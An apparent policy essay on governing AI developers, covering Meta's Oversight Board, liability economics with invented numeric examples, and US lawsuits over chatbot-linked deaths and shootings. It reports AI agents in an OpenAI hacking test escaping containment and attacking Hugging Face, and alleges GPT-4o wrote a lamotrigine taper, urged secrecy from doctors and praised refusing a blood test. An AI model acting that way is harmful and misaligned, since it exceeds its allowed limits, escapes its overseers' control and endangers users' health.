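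Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company and include lawyers, academics and journalists. They review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow their ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. They can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but the company only has to consider these and reply in public.

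By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's original decision. It had also made 86 recommendations, and Meta had carried out, or reported progress on, most of them. The totals have grown since, but the board can still hear only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, so most of its influence has to come through recommendations that Meta may refuse. The adoption rate is an ambiguous measure of that influence, because a company can accept ten small changes and reject the one that would cost it money.

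The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Meta suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and it gave Meta six months to reconsider. Meta then set a term of two years. The board clearly changed the decision, but it is much harder to establish whether that change, or its decisions to restore or remove posts, made anyone safer.

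Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company for information, and in 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. Its remit is also narrow. It doesn't decide how Meta's algorithms rank posts or which products the company launches. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily.

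Two features of Meta's Oversight Board would suit an AI oversight board. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, and the members' formal decisions are public. But Meta can obey a ruling at little expense by restoring a post, whereas an order to delay a major AI model could cost a developer a great deal of money. The board also mostly reviews decisions after they have taken effect. That is tolerable when a company has deleted a post, but not when it has released a model's files for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

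The table separates evidence that each body acted from evidence that it reduced harm.

| Body | Stop authority | Access to information | Source of funding | Evidence that it acted | Evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring board | Recommends; the sponsor decides | Both groups' results, twice a year in the hormone trials | The trial's sponsor | Strong | Fairly good for the 2002 hormone trial, thanks to its placebo group |
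| Research ethics board | Can refuse to let a study begin | Researchers' documents, which it may not check | Its university, or fees for reviews | Strong | Very weak; no validated measure |
| Bank risk committee and risk officer | Only through the bank's board and chief executive | Internal risk reports | The bank | Limited; most of their work is private | Mixed: an association with quality, no effect from a legal requirement |
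| INPO | None; the regulator can close a plant | Inspections on site | Nuclear companies | Strong | Weak; plants improved, but with no comparison group |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on individual posts only | What Meta provides, sometimes incomplete | A trust that Meta pays into | Strong | Very weak |

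## How liability changes what a developer spends on safety

Liability works through a developer's costs rather than through people, as a board does, so it can have an effect even if no outsider ever sees the company's plans. Economists have a standard model of how much care a company takes when it expects to pay for accidents. The model's arithmetic is simple, so it is fairly easy to see where AI developers might depart from it.

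### Precaution and expected damages

If a company spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)* and would cause harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. Spending on care is efficient when it minimizes this sum. Beyond that level, further precautions cost more than the expected harm they prevent.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm, *h*, from every accident it causes. Its expected cost is therefore *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is its spending on safety and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending. Society's expected cost is the same, so a company that minimises its own costs also minimises society's (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for Accidents*).

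In an invented example, an AI release could lead to an accident that costs $500 million. The developer can take no precaution, a moderate one for $5 million or an extensive one for $12 million. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

| Precaution | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost, and the company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
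| None | 4% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate (5) | 1% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Extensive (12) | 0.5% | 2.5 | 14.5 | 12 |

The moderate precaution is best because the extensive one costs $7 million more and prevents only $2.5 million more in expected harm.

American lawyers know a version of this comparison as the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it in a 1947 case. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. To match the economists' rule, a court has to apply the formula separately to each increase in precaution. The moderate precaution costs $5 million and prevents $15 million of expected harm, so a developer that omits it is negligent. Moving from the moderate to the extensive precaution fails the test because it costs another $7 million and prevents only another $2.5 million of expected harm. A court that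 compared the extensive precaution only with doing nothing would wrongly require it, because its total cost of $12 million is less than the $17.5 million of expected harm it prevents.

If the court sets the standard of care correctly, a negligence rule also leads the company to take the moderate precaution. Once the company has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing, so it pays only the $5 million and the victims bear the remaining risk.

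### Whether to release at all

The two rules lead to different decisions about whether to release. Suppose the release would earn $7 million before these costs. Under strict liability, the developer's best option if it releases is to spend $5 million on the precaution and expect to pay another $5 million in damages. It would lose $3 million on average, so it doesn't release.

Under negligence, the company spends the $5 million, owes nothing and keeps $2 million, so it releases the model. Outsiders can expect to lose $5 million, which leaves society $3 million worse off even though the company has taken the care the court required.

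Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, makes the same point with taxis. Careful taxi drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. If the drivers don't have to pay for those accidents, competition keeps fares below the full cost of the rides, people take too many taxis, and there are too many accidents. Strict liability would raise fares and reduce the number of rides. Economists call how carefully someone drives the level of care, and how much they drive the level of activity.

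An AI developer's level of activity includes how many models it trains, how many agents it runs and how widely it releases them. A court that applied negligence to the Hugging Face attack would ask whether OpenAI had contained and monitored its agents properly. It would be less likely to ask whether the results justified running about 1,200 of them at once. Shavell notes in his 2008 article that the extra activity matters more when the remaining risk is large. That risk seems likely to be large for a technology that its developers can't yet control reliably.

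Negligence also gives developers too little reason to do safety research. A judge can fault a developer for ignoring a known safeguard, but would find it much harder to fault one for not inventing a better safeguard. If $2 million of research would halve the remaining 1% risk in the example, a company under strict liability would do the research because it would save $2.5 million in expected damages. Under negligence, a company that had already met the standard would save nothing by doing it.

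Courts also need less information to apply strict liability. To apply the negligence rule properly, a court must know what care the company took and what care would have been best, which for an AI model means estimating how much a given test or monitor lowers the chance of an accident. If the court mistakenly required the extensive precaution, the company would find it cheaper to take the moderate one and pay for accidents, at a cost of $10 million instead of $12 million, so it would cancel the $7 million release, as it would under strict liability. If the court mistakenly required no precaution, the company would take none and release the model, at a net cost to society of $13 million.

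Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a negligence rule can also discourage a developer from investigating or recording a risk, because the record could later help a victim prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so such a record is less damaging to the developer.

The main argument against strict liability is that a developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its work. The example assumed that the $7 million was the release's whole value to society. If users would also gain $10 million more than they paid, the release would be worth $17 million against total costs of $10 million. Strict liability would still prevent it, because the company would expect to lose $3 million, while a negligence rule would let it go ahead. Which rule is better depends partly on whether uncompensated harm or unrewarded benefit is larger,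 and nobody has good estimates of either for AI. A subsidy could in principle reward the developer for the benefit separately.

Liability rules also affect how much care victims take. Hugging Face can repair flaws in its own systems, but it has less financial reason to do so if someone else will always pay for a break-in. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who took too little care cannot recover damages. Even with that defence, no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives to limit how much of a risky activity they do. Strict liability therefore has its clearest advantage where victims can do little to protect themselves.

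American courts usually apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep the first condition but drop the second, because the second exempts common dangers such as hunting and construction. Few companies train frontier models, so the second condition may not shield them from strict liability. It could shield the many businesses that use AI agents once such use becomes common, even if the agents remain dangerous.

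### When most victims recover nothing

So far, every victim has recovered the full loss. Now suppose that only one in four does, because the others never learn who harmed them or can't prove it. Under strict liability, the company's expected damages fall to $5 million with no precaution and $1.25 million with the moderate one. Including damages, the moderate precaution would cost the company $6.25 million, so it prefers to take none. It also prefers to release the model, because the $7 million it would earn exceeds the $5 million it expects to pay, even though the expected harm to society is still $20 million.

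If the court multiplies damages by four, a victim who collects damages receives $2 billion. The company pays that sum after a quarter of accidents, an average of $500 million per accident, so its expected costs return to the figures in the table. It would again take the moderate precaution if it released the model, but with only $7 million to earn, it would again decide not to release it.

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) bases its theory on this reasoning. It argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Compensatory and punitive damages together should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. In the example, that means $500 million in compensation and $1.5 billion in punitive damages.

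For deterrence, the size of the award should depend on how easily the company could have escaped liability, but juries tend to focus on how badly it behaved. In an American case about bedbugs, two motel guests each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Each guest's total was about 38 times the compensation, which would be right under the formula if about one such guest in 38 recovered damages. If every guest was sure to sue and win, deterrence would not justify any multiplier, even if the motel's conduct was disgraceful.

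An AI developer would need different multipliers for different harms. A large break-in at a technology company is hard to miss, while the victim of a stolen bank password may never trace the theft to a developer. If victims recovered damages in half of the break-ins and one in 50 of the password thefts, the multipliers would be 2 and 50.

Courts would have difficulty estimating these fractions because nobody counts most of the cases that escape liability. If victims really recovered half the time and the court still multiplied damages by four, the company would expect to pay twice the harm it caused. It would still choose the moderate precaution, but a release would have to earn $15 million to be worthwhile, so the company would cancel some releases that society should want. A company can also change the fraction by hiding evidence, and a multiplier makes hiding more profitable because concealing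 one accident would save $2 billion instead of $500 million. A multiplier also doesn't help when the company couldn't pay even the original damages.

The damages multiplier is a little less necessary under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care avoids all liability, while under strict liability care only makes payments rarer. In the example, the moderate precaution stops being worthwhile under strict liability when fewer than one victim in three recovers damages, and under negligence when fewer than one in four does. Higher damages also do less harm under a clear negligence standard, since a careful company never pays them. If the standard is unclear, they may lead companies to spend too much on care.

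### Liability or rules set in advance

A legislature could instead require the precaution before the release. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risks;
- whether companies could pay for the harm in full;
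- whether they might never face a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Liability often makes better use of information than regulation does, because a company that expects to pay for harm can use everything it knows about its own precautions, while a regulator has to write a rule with less information. AI developers know their models much better than any government does, and a detailed rule could be out of date within months. But some useful rules require little technical knowledge. A regulator wouldn't have needed to understand OpenAI's prototype to require that serious alerts from a test reach someone with the power to stop the test. The developer's advantage in knowledge is also smaller when its own staff don't understand what a model is doing.

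A company's limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favour regulation for the worst harms, since a regulator can require precautions even against losses the company could not cover.

Regulation also has an advantage over liability for many AI harms because the developer may avoid being sued. Each victim's loss may be small or hard to trace. Some damage, such as election interference or a general decline in the reliability of information, may not give anyone grounds to sue. Hugging Face, by contrast, could identify its losses and knew within days who had caused them, so it was about as well placed to sue as any victim of AI could be.

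The costs of running each system are harder to compare. Liability costs little until someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. In his 2008 article, Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Victims won't sue if their loss is smaller than the cost of suing, even if the prospect of a lawsuit would have led the company to take a very cheap precaution. Since only a handful of companies build the most capable models, inspecting them all would probably cost little compared with the possible harm, but inspecting every business that uses AI would cost much more.

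Shavell concludes that liability should be the main way to control the risks behind ordinary torts, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. AI development creates both kinds of risk, since a chatbot could give one customer bad advice and a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Sensible rules would therefore treat these harms differently.

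Liability and regulation can also support each other. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, a regulator could require a minimum level of containment for every test of a model's hacking ability. A developer running an unusually dangerous test would still have a reason to exceed that minimum, because it might have to pay if agents escaped. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. However, a wealthy industry can also lobby legislatures to change liability law.

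### What customers will pay for

Customers might make developers careful without any lawsuit or regulation. Shavell explains when this works in his 1980 article, using the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dangerous ones or insist on lower prices, so restaurants have good reason to keep their kitchens clean. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because nobody can tell that it is safer. Restaurants may then stay dirtier than diners would like.

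AI customers are often in the second position. A business can test whether a chatbot insults people, but it can't easily judge how well the developer contains its experimental models. People outside the market are even worse off. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying a safer product from OpenAI, because the prototype that did most of the damage was never for sale.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how much safety investment the market produces when businesses do bear the cost of unsafe AI. One developer supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much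 further training to do, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot both lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its competitors, and the second benefit disappears when the agencies are considered as a group. Competition among businesses that use AI can therefore favour safety in this market, although very strong competition can reduce profits so much that total spending on safety falls.

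The developer is more likely to spend too little, because its training makes the model safer for every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. As an invented example, if better training would save each of ten agencies $1 million and the developer could recover 40% of that, it would spend up to $4 million on work worth $10 million to the agencies. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee alone.

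Tsoy also argues that if the law moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, spending on safety doesn't change, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mostly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall. Within a supply chain, then, the total that companies must pay may matter more than which of them pays first. This argument assumes that the companies have a contract and can afford their share. It doesn't apply to a company outside the contract, like Hugging Face, which couldn't recover the cost of OpenAI's test through a fee.

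The model makes other restrictive assumptions. It leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only errors that become rarer with more training data. In the main version, the developer suffers no damage to its reputation and is not liable for accidents. The agencies are identical, none can use AI to drive the others out of business, and regulators enforce safety rules perfectly. The model's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. The model gives some reason to expect the market to reduce rude or misleading answers, provided that businesses lose money over them, but no reason to expect the market to reduce the risk of a secret test going wrong or of an attack on a power grid.

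### Races and overconfidence

The standard model assumes that a developer knows the odds and counts the same costs as society does. In a race for customers, a developer may also count costs that society doesn't. Suppose the release from the earlier example is worth $100 million, and the moderate precaution delays it long enough for a competitor to take customers worth $12 million. Under strict liability, the company now keeps $80 million without the precaution and $78 million with it, so it skips the precaution.

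For society, the precaution is still worth taking. Customers who choose the competitor still get a product, so most of the company's $12 million loss is somebody else's gain. Damages above about $567 million, not far above the actual harm of $500 million, would outweigh the cost of the delay. Under negligence, the result depends on whether the court counts the lost customers as part of the burden of the precaution. If it does, the burden is $17 million and the prevented harm is $15 million, so the court would excuse the company for racing.

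Liability has an advantage over a voluntary delay because it can apply to every developer. A competitor that expects to pay for its own accidents has more reason to delay as well, and fewer customers will switch to it. The advantage is smaller if the competitor operates where victims can't sue it, or if developers expect to gain so much from winning the race that ordinary damages hardly matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the contest for market share among frontier developers as "existential" and says that it distorts their research spending. Safety research also suffers because its costs come early and other companies can use the results. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a professional interest in the case for insurance, but the company didn't fund the research.

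Overconfidence has much the same effect as a low chance of being sued. A developer that believes its risk is a quarter of the true figure will expect to pay $5 million without a precaution and $1.25 million with the moderate one, the same as if only one victim in four recovered damages. Multiplying damages by four could correct for the mistake in principle, but a court would have to know how far the company had underestimated its risk, and no multiplier would influence a company certain that its model was safe.

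Competition can then favour the developer with the worst judgement, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose five developers have identical models with a true accident risk of 4%, and each could earn $7 million from a release. They estimate the risk at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 7%, so on average they are right. Each knows that the moderate precaution would cut the risk by three quarters. Under strict liability with full damages, four of the five decide not to release. The one that estimated 1% expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it releases its model without the precaution, at an expected net cost to society of $13 million.

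Trout considers overconfidence likely in a young industry with many start-ups and optimistic founders. Shavell adds that companies cannot perfectly control their employees, so staff may take too little care even when their managers judge the risk correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues would address the winner's curse by requiring every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain important precautions, whatever its own estimate of the risk. In the example, a rule requiring the moderate precaution would stop even the most optimistic developer from releasing a model without it, and would cut the real risk from 4% to 1%.

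## What courts can already make AI developers pay for

Liability makes a developer more careful only if courts would order it to pay. In an American court, a victim has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless or supplied a defective product, that this caused her harm, and that the law compensates people for that kind of harm. If she fails to show any one of these, she recovers nothing, and even if she shows them all, the developer can raise defences. Suits over deaths after chatbot use have so far led to early rulings and some settlements, but no reported jury verdict.

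### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine a day. After learning that she would lose her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents allege that the model she used, GPT-4o, wrote a day-by-day schedule that reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died around 12 February, two days after her last dose. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

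Parents whose daughter died during a drug taper advised by ChatGPT sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the model was an older one it no longer offers. No court has ruled on the allegations.

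### Duty, and harm done by someone else

Wan's parents should have little trouble showing that OpenAI owed a duty of care, because the company could hardly claim that it did not expect a question about medication. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI has said more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

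Duty is much harder to establish when a user harms somebody else. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee. Each state has its own tort law, so courts in different states could reach opposite results about the same model.

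Two sets of suits over mass shootings test this point. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families filed seven suits in San Francisco, claiming that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Later suits allege that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this version of the decision, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

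The other suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the company had noticed the user. The families there must still persuade a court that noticing a dangerous user creates a duty to third parties. If it does, a developer that monitors its users takes on a legal risk that a less watchful competitor avoids, unless courts also treat the failure to monitor as careless.

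Sometimes the victim can't identify the user. In St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings, a woman is suing only the maker of a chatbot that, she alleges, altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at the request of people she does not name. Her claims include negligence and several forms of strict product liability (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*).

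A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up most of its control over what people do with it. If someone strips the safeguards from such a model and uses it to write a computer worm, the victim could argue that the developer should have expected this, since people often remove safeguards from open models. The developer could answer that somebody else changed the model after its release, or that the attacker could have used a competitor's open model instead. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically don't apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. The victim might then have to show that publishing the weights was careless, or sue the person who altered the model, who may be anonymous or have no money.

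### Carelessness or a defective product

Wan's parents are claiming negligence and a defective product. To win the product claim, they must first show that ChatGPT is a product.

The leading ruling on whether strict product liability covers software comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to chatbots on the app, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that strict product liability does not apply to software because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

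On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument in part. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from "ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims go ahead, but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent, Alphabet (MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025).

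Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* points out that the ruling came on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Her ruling also does not bind the California courts that will hear Wan's case. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI still argues, in the Florida State suits, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

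It is hard to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a schedule for stopping lamotrigine consists of words, and a product claim against the publisher of a book containing it would probably fail. The Wan complaint tries to solve this problem by locating the defect in the rules that govern what the chatbot says. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, bars its models from reproducing copyrighted text and doesn't let users override that rule, but it gives less force to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents' lawyers argue that the copyright rule shows OpenAI knew how to build the limit their daughter needed.

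That comparison helps show that OpenAI could set firm limits, but not that a similar limit on medical advice would be sensible. Under one of California's tests for a design defect, a jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A ban on all discussion of medication would take useful answers away from millions of people. The parents have a much better case if they ask for a rule against writing a plan to stop an anti-seizure drug without a doctor, which would take little of value from users.

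Developers also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as free speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that they are speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and people do have a strong interest in receiving information from chatbots. But she left the issue open for later in the case, and the argument is weaker against a claim about age checks or warnings than against one about what the chatbot should have said.

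### Causation, and who holds the evidence

Wan's parents must show that the schedule probably caused her death. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine. But a test after her death found only 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower end of the usual therapeutic range. She described confusion and lost time as the dose fell, and raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times, according to a New York Times review of more than 270,000 messages summarised in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug.

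OpenAI could also argue that she would have stopped taking the drug anyway, since she was worried about it before she asked ChatGPT. But it would probably be enough for the parents to show that, without ChatGPT's advice, she would have reduced the dose more slowly or told a doctor. They don't have to show that ChatGPT gave her the idea of stopping.

Suicide cases are usually harder to win because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. Garcia's wrongful death claim survived the first challenge, but she would still have had to prove causation at trial.

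Families can often read the conversations on the user's account, but they can't see the developer's safety tests, internal warnings or reasons for releasing a model. A stranger the user attacked usually can't see the conversations either. American courts let claimants demand such records from the other side, a process called discovery, but defendants often try to have the case dismissed before much discovery takes place. An early ruling like Conway's can therefore matter a great deal to a claimant, even though it doesn't decide any facts.

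The claim against Google in the Garcia case shows how internal warnings can count against a company. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the model that its employees later took to Character, and some of its staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway found that these allegations supported a plausible inference that Google knew Character was distributing a defective product. The law professor Eric Goldman objects that the court could not consider at this stage anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). His objection is fair, but it is also a reason to hold a trial, where Google could produce that evidence.

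### Which losses count

Families have been able to sue for wrongful death for well over a century, so Wan's parents would not need courts to recognise a new category of harm. But under the economic loss rule, someone who loses money without injury to her body or property usually can't recover it in negligence unless she had a special relationship with the defendant. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents out of the neighbourhood.

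The rule keeps one accident from producing a long chain of claims, but it excludes many of the losses that AI is likely to cause. A user who pays a tax penalty after bad advice from a chatbot, or a shop that can't trade because an AI agent has disabled its supplier, may have no negligence claim for the lost money. The user might sue for breach of contract, but the developer wrote the contract and may have limited its liability in it.

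State attorneys general can fill part of this gap because they don't have to show that each resident suffered an injury. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The alleged harms include poor tax advice as well as violence and suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and wants to hold Altman personally liable (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026), but all these claims are still allegations.

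### Defences, and what California's AB 316 removes

A developer can argue that the victim was partly to blame. California courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault. If a jury put a family's loss at $10 million and the victim's share at 30%, the family would receive $7 million. In the case brought by Wan's parents, OpenAI could point out that she refused a blood test that might have revealed her falling drug level. Her parents allege that ChatGPT praised her for refusing.

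Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because their text comes from the company's own system. In a California trial over social media addiction, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. The judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026, reasoning that the companies' design features had caused harm regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Lawyers for families like Wan's rely on the same distinction between design and content.

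Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to everyone from the original developer to the business that uses the system, including anyone who alters an open model.

AB 316 doesn't create strict liability. A claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. A law-firm article on Mondaq says the barred defence was always legally doubtful. It gives the example of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

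The statute may therefore change fewer results than its wording suggests. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-4o chose by itself to write Wan's schedule, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. The two arguments are similar when a model does something its developer did not expect. A court that accepted "we could not have predicted it" too readily would in effect allow much of the defence that the statute bars.

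### Where the cases stand

The table gives the latest reported stage of each case at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The app's design led to a teenager's suicide | Ruling in May 2025 let the main claims proceed; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT led to a teenager's suicide | Allegations, filed in August 2025 |
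| Wan v. OpenAI | ChatGPT's advice on medication led to a death | Allegations, filed in October 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to report a future shooter | Allegations, first filed in April 2026 |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT helped a shooter | Allegations; OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
| Social media trial (Meta and YouTube) | The platforms' design harmed a child | Jury verdict for the claimant, upheld by the trial judge in June 2026 |

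On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They too pointed out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but did not block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 similar suits against OpenAI and pause them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Cedric Lacey's suit over his son among them. Coordination saves the families from arguing the same legal questions separately, but an early loss on any of them could hurt every family's case. As of 1 December,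 the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Character and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in other states. Settling spares the families years of litigation and the risk of losing, but it also means that no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling.

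### What Character's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* puts its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character's intellectual property. The licence is non-exclusive, so Character could still sell the rest of the business (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company will close the platform if no buyer wants to run it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

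Chapter 11 stops creditors from collecting their debts while the court supervises a sale or reorganisation, and a court-approved plan can bind creditors who voted against it, as a Delaware Bar Foundation article explains. An injured person with an unpaid claim is normally one of those creditors and has to file the claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. A claim filed on time may still be contested. In *In re Promise Healthcare Group, LLC* (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, 2023), a man met the deadline for his claim of negligent hospital care, but the trustee objected that it was too old.

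Secured lenders are paid first from the assets that back their loans, so injury claimants may receive only part of what they are owed. If $30 million were left for $60 million of ordinary claims, a family with a $2 million claim would get $1 million. A family that had already received its settlement money would generally be much safer.

Families with a claim against Google may be better off, because one defendant's bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect the others. In 2024, a Delaware judge refused to extend such protection to other defendants in a suit against the former owner of the social network Parler (Cameron, 2024, *Parler's Ex-Owner Can't Broaden Automatic Stay, Court Says*). But the families suing Google would have to prove that Google itself was responsible for an app that another company ran.

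### The Hugging Face break-in under the same rules

Hugging Face has better evidence of causation than Wan's parents do, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face would also have a reasonable argument on duty, since a company that tests how well agents can hack should expect that escaped agents might attack someone. The warnings before the break-in would help it show that OpenAI was careless.

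The first difficulty is the kind of loss. Nobody died or was injured, and a court would have to decide how much of the clean-up cost was property damage and how much was purely economic. Hugging Face's own claim might succeed on that point, but a claim by a customer who lost a week's work because the platform was down would probably fail. Product liability doesn't help either of them, because OpenAI never sold the prototype.

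Federal computer-crime law lets some victims of hacking sue, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. It also rules out suits for negligently designed software. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue that the agents escaped through unknown flaws.

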